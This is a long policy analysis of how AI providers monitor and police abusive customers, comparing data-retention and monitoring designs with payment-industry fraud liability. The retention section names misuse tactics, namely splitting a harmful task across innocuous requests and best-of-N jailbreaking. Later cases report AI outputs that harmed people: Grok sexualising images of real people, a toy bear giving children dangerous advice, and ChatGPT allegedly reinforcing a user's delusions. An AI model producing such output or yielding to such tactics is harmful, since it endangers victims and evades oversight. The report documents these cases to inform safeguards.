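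Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies shows that it would give up a noticeable amount of revenue for a cause its leaders cared about. The ban is weaker evidence of how the company treats suspected abusers, because it depends on who owns a customer, not what the customer does. It would cut off a Chinese-owned design studio in Singapore that used Claude only to write invoices, but not an American fraudster.

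### The 30-day storage rule

Anthropic's second decision limited zero data retention, because automated checks on one request at a time can miss an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking parts. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in a later one, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Attackers can also use best-of-N jailbreaking, sending hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that the model will answer one.

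By April 2026, Anthropic had completed an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 and began requiring that all requests and replies be stored for 30 days. The rule also covered Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and is open only to approved partners. Companies with zero data retention agreements could keep them for older models but had to accept storage to use the new ones.

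Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that, by default, no employee could read the stored text. If an automated system flagged a conversation, a small set of approved reviewers could open it, and a log that they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted most conversations after 30 days but could keep flagged ones for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*.

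Some customers objected at once. On 10 June, Reuters cited a report by The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. Windows Central reported that Microsoft feared a safety investigation could expose its customers' data or its own plans to a rival. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with questions it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* says that many other businesses also declined to use the model. Banks, hospitals and law firms had particular difficulty with the rule, because privacy law or professional duties restrict who may hold their clients' information.

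Anthropic has not said how much revenue it lost. The loss could have been substantial, since about 250 of its customers each spent at least $10 million a year. If 100 of those had taken all their business elsewhere, Anthropic would have lost at least $1 billion, or about 3 per cent of its revenue over the year to September 2026. The actual loss was probably smaller because customers who refused the rule could keep buying older Claude models.

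In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike the rule and that it could hurt the company commercially, above all if rival providers did not adopt something similar. But it called the stored data essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

OpenAI instead promised on 19 August to keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) noted that providers of some recent models had required customers to let them keep sensitive content. The post did not name Anthropic, but customers unhappy with the June rule would have recognised it as a sales pitch.

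News of a change at Anthropic leaked the next day. On 1 September the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers would store the conversations themselves. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention.

### How the two monitoring systems work

Both systems look for patterns across many requests without letting the provider's employees read the requests. They differ in where the warning goes when software finds something suspicious.

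If a bank uses Claude under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its requests and Claude's replies go into a storage account that the bank rents from a cloud company and encrypts with its own keys. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anthropic and the cloud company keep no copies after the transfer. Automated systems then scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop biological or hacking capabilities and for signs that someone has stolen an employee's login details.

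If the systems find a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no requests or replies. The bank's security staff collect it and compare it with the conversations in the bank's own storage. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring instead of Anthropic. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays for storage. The customer also has to find people to investigate the warnings, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

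OpenAI's system reads conversations in much the same way. Either the customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them under encryption keys that only the customer holds. The customer receives the full warning, while OpenAI learns only what type of activity the system found and how serious it was. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer who disagrees can investigate and send OpenAI the relevant conversations to appeal.

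| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or a cloud company | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| What the provider's staff can read | Flagged conversations | No conversations | The type and severity of the activity |
| Who investigates a flag | Approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, with OpenAI deciding on any penalty |

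Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said the original disagreement was about evidence. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. He said this before Anthropic announced its new system, which also gives the customer the alert.

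Sending the alert to the customer works well if the customer is a victim. When a thief uses a bank employee's stolen login to plan attacks, the bank has a strong incentive to investigate. Its staff also know whether the employee was supposed to be testing the bank's defences that week, whereas an outside reviewer would have to ask.

The same arrangement works badly if the customer is the abuser. If the managers of a surveillance company told their engineers to build illegal spyware with Claude, the Safety Case would go to the company that ordered the work. Anthropic can still block individual requests as they arrive, and it chooses which organisations are eligible. These precautions make the problem less likely, but if they fail, the company responsible for the investigation is the one with the most to lose from it.

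OpenAI's signal gives it an independent reason to act, but is weak evidence of abuse. A label such as "serious hacking activity" could describe a criminal or a company hired to test its clients' security. Suppose OpenAI receives that label for 100 customers, 20 of whom are abusers. If it banned them all, 80 of the bans would be wrongful. If it first asked for an explanation, 70 of the honest customers might share conversations that cleared them. Of the remaining 30, 20 would be abusers, which raises the probability of abuse from 20 to 67 per cent. The ten honest customers still under suspicion might include law firms that cannot share their clients' secrets.

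Under these systems, neither company's employees can read the conversations, but software has to read them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* stressed this difference in early September. At that time, neither company had published its criteria for unsafe activity or an independent audit of its design. Without an audit, customers have to trust that the software passes on only what the company says it passes on, and outsiders cannot measure how much abuse it finds.

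### The state of the rollout

Anthropic deployed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with a first group of customers in late November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). Pogorelec reported on 25 November that the system was in public beta for eligible organisations. They could use it through Anthropic, AWS or Google Cloud, but not yet through Microsoft's platform.

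Most business customers remained under the June rule. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default in late November, including for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had added to the list that month. The temporary exemption for eligible organisations covered only their own internal business applications, although the providers of some products built on Claude could pass it on to business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic could withdraw the exemption, for instance because of misuse.

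OpenAI had begun to offer zero data retention with Private Safety Processing, which requires customers to set up their own storage. However, its promise was less absolute than the August announcement suggested. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from particular customers on particular models if it warns them in writing. It can then store their conversations in encrypted form without human review. If it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also let staff read conversations that its systems have flagged.

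These powers bring OpenAI closer to Anthropic's June rule, but OpenAI uses them on one customer at a time. This spares the honest majority of customers, but OpenAI must first suspect a customer from limited signals, and the written warning gives a guilty customer time to leave or change its behaviour.

### Commercial retreat or better design

Anthropic may well have retreated to protect its sales. By the time it announced the new system, 12 weeks after the June rule took effect, large customers had complained and its main competitor had declined to follow. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributed the change to pushback from business customers, and quoted Anthropic as saying it was addressing their feedback on price, data retention and safeguards.

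The temporary exemption is the hardest part to explain on safety grounds. In August, Anthropic said it needed stored data to catch attacks that span many requests. From September, it let eligible customers use the same models without storage, almost three months before the replacement system was in public beta. If the August statement was right, Anthropic accepted a gap in its monitoring to keep those customers. It could have kept the June rule until the replacement was ready and lost some sales in the meantime.

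Anthropic can answer that it solved a real problem. The new system still makes customers store data that Anthropic's software can search, as The Stack noted, so they have not escaped monitoring. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Many of them accepted the need for monitoring but could not let another company's employees read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, which their own staff already had permission to read.

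Anthropic must have started work on that scale well before OpenAI's announcement on 19 August, so it was not simply copying its competitor. The company may still have started because customers were refusing to buy.

The exemption also went to organisations that were probably less dangerous than the average customer. A large bank using Claude for its own staff is easier to identify and hold responsible than a reseller with thousands of anonymous users. But large banks also tend to spend a great deal, so either their low risk or their spending could explain the exemption. Spending would be a less convincing explanation if Anthropic had given the same exemption to small customers, such as a two-doctor clinic.

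Commercial pressure probably determined when Anthropic changed the rule and who got the exemption, but Anthropic kept monitoring because it was concerned about attacks. The final design is weaker than the June rule for customers who might be abusers, because no independent person reads the flagged conversations. It may be stronger when the main danger is a customer's employees or passwords.

The dispute also shows a cost missing from the threshold model, which covers only one account at a time. Anthropic stood to lose customers who wanted privacy but had no intention of breaking its rules. Suppose a monitoring rule lets a provider stop 50 abusers, each of whom would have done $50,000 of harm, but drives two large customers to a competitor. The rule prevents $2.5 million of harm. If the provider would have borne 20 per cent of that harm and earned a margin of $2 million on each departing customer,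 it saves $500,000 but loses $4 million.

Most of that $4 million goes to the competitor that gains the customers, so society as a whole doesn't lose it. If every provider adopted the rule, the two customers couldn't switch to one without it and might accept it. A provider acting alone can therefore have a strong financial reason to drop a rule that would be worth keeping across the industry. Anthropic described this danger when it worried that competitors would not follow.

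### Grok's image tools

In the other public cases, companies disclosed less about money, and in most of them the company acted after outsiders had exposed the problem. In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by its owner xAI, to edit photographs of women and children to make them look nearly naked. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

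On 9 January, xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, but the tools remained free in the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's office objected that the company had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation.

X argued that the restriction would help it hold abusers to account, and a payment card does make a user easier to trace. The restriction also excluded most potential abusers, because most X users do not subscribe. But it cost xAI little or no revenue and could have brought in new subscriptions, which started at a few dollars a month. Meta's penalty bids had a similar weakness.

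By 14 January, X said it had stopped Grok on its network from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, including for subscribers. This was a better test of the company's willingness to refuse paying customers, but it came only after governments had threatened its access to whole markets. The block was also incomplete, as Reuters reporters found in early February that Grok sometimes still made sexualised images of people even when told the subjects had not consented.

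### OpenAI and the talking teddy bear

In November 2025, the US consumer group PIRG published tests of toys that use AI models to talk to children. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on an OpenAI model. It told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and it discussed sexual practices. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy took its toys off the market and said it would review their safety.

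FoloToy's bear was back on sale before the end of the month, with access to newer OpenAI models. The company said it had spent a week testing and strengthening its safeguards. Outsiders could not easily judge whether a week was enough or find out what OpenAI had required before restoring access.

Neither company said what the account was worth, but it cannot have mattered much to OpenAI. Even 10,000 bears that each used $2 of processing a month would have brought in only $240,000 a year. OpenAI also had a bigger toy customer in Mattel, the maker of Barbie, with which it had announced a partnership five months earlier. A frightening story about a teddy bear could have lost OpenAI more money than FoloToy would ever pay it.

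The quick restoration is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI wanted FoloToy's money. It may have been the right treatment for a customer who was careless and then fixed the product. The suspension is better evidence about how OpenAI detects violations, because OpenAI received the text of the bear's conversations through its API but acted only after PIRG published them.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

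Microsoft sells cloud storage and AI models to governments as well as companies. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft employees were already protesting its contracts with the Israeli military, and some occupied an executive's office later that month.

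Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that it had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The military remained a customer for other services. According to The Guardian, the unit had already moved its recordings out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the original report.

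The Associated Press had reported that a three-year contract Microsoft signed with the ministry, starting in 2021, was worth $133 million. That is about $44 million a year, or less than 0.02 per cent of Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year, and Microsoft cut only some of its services to the ministry. The larger commercial risk may have been that other governments would wonder whether they could rely on Microsoft after it withdrew services from one of them.

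Microsoft said it had not read the customer's stored data during the investigation, out of respect for privacy. It relied on its own business records, such as contracts, emails and usage figures, which it already had before the newspaper report. In May 2025, it had said that an earlier review found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It changed its conclusions after journalists gave it a specific allegation to check.

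### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic still sells the models it has already released, so the pause costs it the extra revenue a newer model would bring. It has not estimated that amount. If a new model raised sales by 5 per cent, each month's delay would cost about $280 million at the company's third-quarter sales rate, close to what it expected to lose from the ban on Chinese-owned companies.

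Anthropic faced more general pressure than Microsoft or xAI did. It announced the pause after one of its researchers publicly resigned and while it was preparing its share sale. Amodei's announcement is evidence that the company will delay income because of possible harm to outsiders, but it doesn't show how Anthropic treats an existing customer who pays well and is probably a fraudster.

Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough to end the pause, so it has the same conflict of interest as when it decides whether to ban a customer. It also faces the problem that undermined the June storage rule. If OpenAI or Google releases a stronger model during the pause, some of Anthropic's customers will leave, and Anthropic will be more tempted to end the pause early with each one it loses.

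### Decisions to keep a customer

A provider that finds probable abuse on a valuable account and decides to keep the customer has no reason to announce that decision, and neither the customer nor the victims are likely to expose it. If nobody had leaked information about the Israeli unit to journalists, Microsoft's May 2025 finding might still be its last public statement on the subject.

This makes the public cases a biased sample. Suppose providers review 40 valuable but suspicious customers in a year, remove 10 and keep 30. If five of the removals and only one of the decisions to keep a customer become public, the providers will look strict to outsiders, even though they kept three-quarters of these customers.

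The bias can also hide good conduct, because providers close many accounts without publicity. A company may not want to embarrass a former customer or reveal how it detected the abuse, so the absence of public cases is not evidence that providers keep their largest abusers. But none of these companies is publicly known to have removed a large, paying customer for defrauding outsiders before anyone else had complained, which would be the most direct test of the revenue argument.

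## Whether making the company pay for harm changes its conduct: evidence from payments

AI providers rarely pay for much of the harm their abusive customers do to other people, but payment companies often do. Contracts between banks require some payment companies to repay victims of fraudulent shops, and since October 2024 British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money. The conduct of these companies is some of the best evidence on whether a company polices its customers more strictly when it pays for the harm they do.

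### How a disputed card payment works

Suppose a woman pays an online shop $200 by card for a coat that never arrives. Her own bank, the issuing bank, gave her the card. The shop's bank accepts card payments for the shop and passes on the takings, often through a payment processor that signs up merchants and does the technical work. Visa or Mastercard runs the network that connects the two banks. If she disputes the payment, it usually goes through these steps:

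1. She tells her bank that the coat never came, normally within about four months.
2. Her bank credits her account, often provisionally, and sends the dispute through the card network to the merchant's bank.
3. The merchant's bank takes the $200 back from the shop and usually charges it a fee. This reversal is called a chargeback.
4. The shop accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as a delivery receipt.
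5. If the two banks still disagree, the card network decides.

If the merchant has vanished, its bank has to pay, because the bank's contract with the network makes it responsible for the merchants it brings in. The bank may then try to recover the money from the processor. The loss therefore falls on companies that could have refused the merchant.

Banks protect themselves by vetting merchants and holding back part of a risky merchant's sales revenue as a reserve. If a shop disappears and leaves $300,000 in chargebacks, a bank with a $100,000 reserve loses $200,000. But a fraudulent shop that stays open and pays its chargebacks costs the bank very little, and the bank keeps earning fees on every sale to a customer who doesn't complain.

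### Penalties for too many disputes

Card networks penalise merchants and their banks when disputes become too common. Visa divides the month's total of fraud reports and disputes by the number of settled transactions, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* by the payment company Checkout.com. A purchase can count twice, once when the cardholder's bank reports it as fraud and again when the bank disputes it.

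On 1 April 2026, Visa cut the threshold for merchants from 2.2 to 1.5 per cent in the United States, Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, as Visa (2025) had announced. Mastercard counts only chargebacks, and its figures below come from the schedule it has used for several years.

| Who exceeds the limit | Monthly threshold | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant, Visa | 1.5%, with at least 1,500 reports and disputes | $8 for each report or dispute |
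| Merchant's bank, Visa | 0.5% to 0.7% | $4 for each report or dispute |
| Merchant's bank, Visa | 0.7% or more | $8 for each report or dispute at merchants with a ratio of at least 0.5% |
| Merchant, Mastercard | 1.5%, with at least 100 chargebacks | $1,000 in the second month, rising to $100,000 a month |
| Merchant, Mastercard | 3%, with at least 300 chargebacks | $1,000 in the second month, rising to $200,000 a month |

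In some regions, Visa's merchant rule exempts small merchants by setting a minimum of 1,500 reports or disputes, which is easy to overlook. SeamlessChex's *New Visa VAMP Rules 2026*, a payment vendor's guide, calculates a penalty of $1,440 a month for a merchant with 10,000 transactions and 180 reports or disputes. In those regions, that merchant would fall far below the minimum.

The minimum also gives fraudsters a reason to split their sales among several shops. Five shops with 1,200 complaints each would all avoid the merchant limit, although they produced 6,000 together. Visa would still count those complaints against the shops' bank, but at a bank that handles ten million transactions a month, they would raise the ratio by only 0.06 percentage points.

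A merchant can also lower its ratio by quickly refunding people who complain. Visa doesn't count disputes that merchants settle through its Rapid Dispute Resolution service, though it still counts fraud reports. Victims get their money back sooner, but a dishonest merchant can repay the few who complain and keep the money of those who don't notice the charge.

### How higher fees can reward tolerance

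Processors commonly charge more to merchants in trades with many disputes. The extra income is partly fair payment for the risk that a merchant will disappear, but it can also make a suspicious merchant more profitable for the processor than an honest one.

Suppose a merchant makes 100,000 sales a month at $50 each, or $5 million, and 2 per cent of them lead to a report or dispute. Visa's penalty is $16,000 a month. If the processor charges this merchant 3 percentage points more than an ordinary shop, it earns an extra $150,000 a month, which leaves $134,000 even if it pays the whole penalty itself. After three months it could cover $400,000 in unpaid chargebacks and still have a small gain.

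This resembles the penalty bids that Meta charged suspected scammers. The processor pays the same flat $8 fee whether the victim lost $20 or $2,000, and it can pass the fee on to the merchant. It would be harder for the processor to treat a penalty as a cost of doing business if the penalty were a share of the merchant's sales and the processor could not recover it.

### What Wachovia knew

In the 2000s, Wachovia, then one of the largest American banks, kept fraudulent telemarketers as customers for years. They persuaded people, many of them elderly, to give them their bank account numbers. The telemarketers or their payment processors then created cheques without the account holder's signature and deposited them at Wachovia, which collected the money from the victims' banks.

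Many victims or their banks sent the cheques back. The returns sometimes exceeded half of the total deposited, according to Finextra's *US regulator updates risk guidance after Wachovia telemarketing probe*. Wachovia's staff noticed, but the bank was slow to close the accounts.

A lawsuit alleged that another bank warned Wachovia in 2003 about a client that had tried to process more than $100,000 in improper withdrawals. Two years later, a Wachovia fraud investigator told colleagues that 79 per cent of the cheques from another client, Suntasia, had been returned, according to the law-firm page *Wachovia lawsuit alleges bank knew of fraud*. Regulators regarded a return rate above 2.5 per cent as a sign of possible fraud. Wachovia kept serving Suntasia until the authorities shut the company down. These are the plaintiffs' claims, but American Banker's *Wachovia OCC Order Called Sign of 'New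 Era'* reported that they relied heavily on the bank's internal emails.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large American banks, found that Wachovia had failed to monitor its return rates or respond to fraud allegations from consumers and other banks (OCC, 2008). In April 2008 Wachovia agreed to pay a $10 million penalty, spend about $8.9 million on consumer education and compensate victims who filed claims. The settlement also required it to check high-risk clients more thoroughly and monitor their returns (OCC, 2008). In December the OCC changed the terms so that victims no longer had to file a claim, and Wachovia posted cheques worth over $150 million to more than 740,000 people.

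Wachovia could already lose money on a returned cheque if the client's account was empty. Otherwise the client paid, and Wachovia still earned its fees. The New York Times reported in 2008 that the bank had collected millions of dollars in fees from such clients. The bank eventually had to pay many times that amount, but this came years after the first warnings, and the managers who kept the accounts open may never have expected it.

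### Recent cases against processors

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has continued to bring similar cases. In June 2025 the British payment company Paddle agreed to pay $5 million to settle claims that it had helped foreign sellers of deceptive computer-repair services charge American consumers. It also accepted a ban on processing payments for telemarketers of technical support. Paddle was the official seller of its clients' products and processed the sales through its own merchant accounts, which the FTC alleged hid the clients from banks and card networks. A reseller of AI models can hide its users from the model's provider in a similar way.

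In the same year, the FTC asked a federal court to hold another processor, Cliq, in contempt. It alleged that Cliq, formerly called CardFlex, had violated a 2015 order requiring it to screen and monitor risky clients. If the allegation is right, one costly case was not enough to change how Cliq treated customers who brought in revenue.

The FTC brings cases against processors it thinks behaved badly, so the cases do not show how most processors behave. They do show that liability for chargebacks does not always stop processors from tolerating abusive merchants, even in an industry that measures complaints every month.

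### Cutting spam sellers off from banks

Two academic studies examined what happens when card networks pressure the banks behind illegal sellers. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam email over three months, identified the sites selling drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and tried to buy from them.

The researchers attempted 120 purchases, and card records for 76 of them identified the merchant's bank. Only 13 banks appeared, and three of them handled payments for more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A seller could replace a blocked website within hours at little cost, but finding another bank took longer and required money up front. They concluded that payments were the weakest point in the business.

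Damon McCoy and colleagues tested that prediction in *Priceless* (2012). They made test purchases over two years to track the banking arrangements of counterfeit drug and software sellers. During that time, companies whose trademarks the sellers were abusing also made purchases, identified the banks and complained to the card networks. The networks could fine a bank that kept processing illegal sales.

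Banks closed many of the accounts, and some sellers went out of business or stopped offering the brands whose owners complained. Others found new banks or began to screen their customers to keep investigators out. The complaints worked best when a brand owner kept making purchases and reporting each new account. The brand owners chose their targets and Visa tightened its rules in the same period, so the study was not a controlled experiment. But the closures followed complaints and then threatened fines, so the pressure on banks probably caused many of them.

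Brand owners, not the banks, found these sellers, because the brands were losing sales and could afford to investigate. People who lose their savings to a phishing email rarely have the means to investigate.

### The British reimbursement rule

British banks provide a better test, because one rule took effect on a known date and changed what almost all of them had to pay. The rule covers authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into making a bank transfer. The victim might think they are paying a builder or moving savings to a safe account. Since the victim approves the payment, the protections that cover stolen cards do not apply.

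Many large banks had followed a voluntary code on refunds. In 2023 they returned 68 per cent of the money their customers lost to scams, compared with 17 per cent at other firms, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The bank that held the fraudster's account usually paid nothing, whether or not it followed the code.

The mandatory rule took effect on 7 October 2024. The victim's bank must normally reimburse an eligible customer within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and can recover half from the bank that received the money. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100 and may refuse a customer who was too careless, but it can do neither if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities. It doesn't cover international payments, transfers to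 cryptocurrency exchanges or ordinary disputes about poor goods.

The receiving bank is in much the same position as an AI provider, because the fraudster is its customer and the victim usually isn't. The rule raised the bank's share of a reimbursed loss from almost nothing to half, more than the 35 per cent that gave the right threshold in the earlier worked example.

### Losses after the rule

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which made the rule, hired Frontier to evaluate it. Frontier compared the year after October 2024 with April to December 2023, and left out the months in between because banks already knew the rule was coming. It counted each scam on the day it happened and adjusted for a summer peak.

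| Measure | April to December 2023 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | about 39,600 | about 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses reimbursed | 54% | 65% |

Monthly losses fell by about 21 per cent, which amounts to £73 million a year. The total that banks paid in reimbursement hardly changed, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. (For the reimbursement figures, Frontier used slightly different periods.)

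The pattern among banks suggests that the rule caused much of the fall. Before the rule, the worst firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the best, relative to the payments they handled. The five firms with the highest rates then cut them by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 per cent, and some of those did not improve. Chance is unlikely to explain falls of more than half at all five of the highest-rate firms, although a firm that had an unusually bad year in 2023 would probably have improved anyway.

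Many firms also said they had begun to monitor incoming payments more closely for "mule" accounts, which criminals use to receive and move stolen money. One firm that had not followed the voluntary code said its chief executive led a review of fraud controls because of the expected cost of reimbursement. The firm then built new detection models and began to hold risky payments for checks. It said its losses were about half what it had forecast.

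Frontier could not measure the rule's effect exactly, because it had no comparable group of British banks outside the rule. The PSR was less cautious and attributed the fall in the number of scams directly to its policy. Some of the improvement probably had other causes, since banks told Frontier they were also responding to more sophisticated scams and trying to keep their customers' trust.

The banks' own figures look much worse. UK Finance (2026), the industry's trade association, reported that APP losses rose by 19 per cent in 2025 to £576.4 million. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reported that they rose again in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, 22 per cent more than a year earlier.

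Much of the difference comes from timing. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and victims of investment fraud may take 18 months on average to report it, so many of the investment losses in the 2025 figures probably date from before the rule. UK Finance's figures also include international payments and larger businesses.

Timing explains less of the rise in purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that don't exist, because those victims usually find out within weeks. Their losses rose 20 per cent to £118.1 million in 2025 and were £66 million in the first half of 2026. Frontier also found that the number of scam payments was rising again by the summer of 2025, mostly in small sums. The rule seems to have reduced fraud in its first year, but the reduction may not have lasted.

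### Side effects of the British rule

Fraudsters appear to have shifted some of their activity to payments the rule does not cover. Losses from international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although they had been growing since well before the rule took effect.

The rule also cost banks £44 million to £56 million a year for fraud prevention and administration. Subtracting that from the £73 million fall in losses leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. If Frontier includes another £18 million in losses from scams that victims had not yet reported, and attributes the entire rise in international fraud to the rule, the result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the rule did more good than harm, because fraud would probably have grown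 without it.

Critics had feared that customers would become careless or invent claims if they expected a refund. Frontier found no sign that customers had become careless, perhaps because only 24 per cent of people in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed. Banks rejected just 0.5 per cent of claims by value as fabricated, though a few suspected more fabrication than they could prove.

The effect on honest customers is less clear. Banks delayed or questioned more payments, mainly risky ones such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. Some people in the industry warned Frontier that payment companies might stop serving riskier customers, as some banks did under Operation Choke Point. Frontier could not quantify this harm, so its net benefit estimate excludes wrongful account closures.

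Reimbursement varied between firms. The PSR (2026) reported that firms had returned 88 per cent of the money in eligible claims by March 2026. When Frontier counted all scam losses, including those outside the rule, the share returned ranged from 21 per cent at one firm to 94 per cent at another. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because it judged the victim careless, while others never used that exception. Even under a mandatory rule, a company that decides whether it must pay has another conflict of interest.

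### Making online platforms pay in the European Union

The British rule puts the cost on banks, although most of these scams begin elsewhere. In 2025, 66 per cent of cases started online and 17 per cent over telephone networks, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association. It wants technology and telephone companies to contribute money. Banks would benefit, but their argument follows the same reasoning as the rule, since a social network that shows the first fraudulent advertisement can also prevent the loss.

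The European Union's new Payment Services Regulation goes a little further. If a fraudster poses as a customer's bank and tricks the customer into paying, the bank must refund the full amount, provided the customer tells both the bank and the police. An online platform that was told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it will then have to compensate the bank, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*.

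The law firm Freshfields describes this part more narrowly, as a right for payment companies to recover losses from hosting services that store illegal content. It says the negotiators discussed broader liability for technology companies but left it out. The Parliament's economic affairs committee approved the agreed text on 5 May 2026, as reported in MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026). The rules should apply about 21 months after official publication, according to Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026), so there is no evidence yet of their effect.

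A platform that is liable only after a warning has a strong reason to act on complaints but little reason to look for fraud nobody has reported. The rule may even discourage the platform from making it easy to complain. It would also seldom apply to an AI provider, because a provider whose model writes a phishing email for a customer doesn't host the email for the public.

### Who pays when a customer misuses an AI model

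Neither US nor EU law gives the victim of an AI-assisted scam an automatic refund from the model's provider. In the United States, a victim could sue for negligence, but would have to show that the provider owed them a duty of care and that its failure to take reasonable care caused their loss. Courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime, and many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

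Showing that the provider knew about abuse in general may not help a plaintiff much. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social networks had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State group use their services. The court held that offering the group the same service as everyone else and failing to remove it did not amount to aiding the attack.

The court took a similar approach to copyright in March 2026, when it ruled for the internet provider Cox. Record companies had sued Cox for continuing to serve subscribers after repeated notices that they were pirating music. They pointed out that Cox had cut off 32 subscribers for piracy while disconnecting more than 600,000 for not paying their bills. The court held that continuing to serve known infringers did not by itself make Cox liable. An AI provider could cite both decisions in its defence,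 although neither concerned negligence or AI.

Product liability, another possible route, makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, sometimes without proof of carelessness. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. In December 2025 the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions.

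The Connecticut case comes closer to third-party harm because the victim was not the chatbot's user. But both suits concern how a chatbot treated a vulnerable user. When a fraudster asks for a persuasive business letter, the product works as intended, so the fraud victim would have trouble identifying a defect.

Section 230 has protected Meta from some claims over scam ads, but it may be less useful to AI providers. It covers information that somebody else supplied, while a model generates its own replies. Two of the legislators who wrote the law have said that it doesn't protect AI-generated text. A provider could answer that the customer supplied the request and decided to send the result, and whether the law applies remains unsettled.

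A new EU directive extends product liability to software, including AI, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss, such as savings lost to a fraudster. It might help a patient injured when an AI-assisted attack disabled a hospital's equipment, if the patient could prove that a defect in the model contributed. The European Commission has dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases.

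The EU's AI Act relies mainly on duties that regulators enforce. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says the Act gives deliberate misuse relatively little attention, although a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive measures against it. The paper also points out that responsibility is divided among the company that makes the model, the company that builds a product on it and the business that uses the product, so each can blame the others when something goes wrong.

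Two 2025 bills in the US Congress take opposite approaches to AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective design or inadequate warnings. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes that professionals make with AI tools, if the developers published details of how their models work. Neither bill is mainly about customers who commit fraud.

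### What AI lacks by comparison with cards

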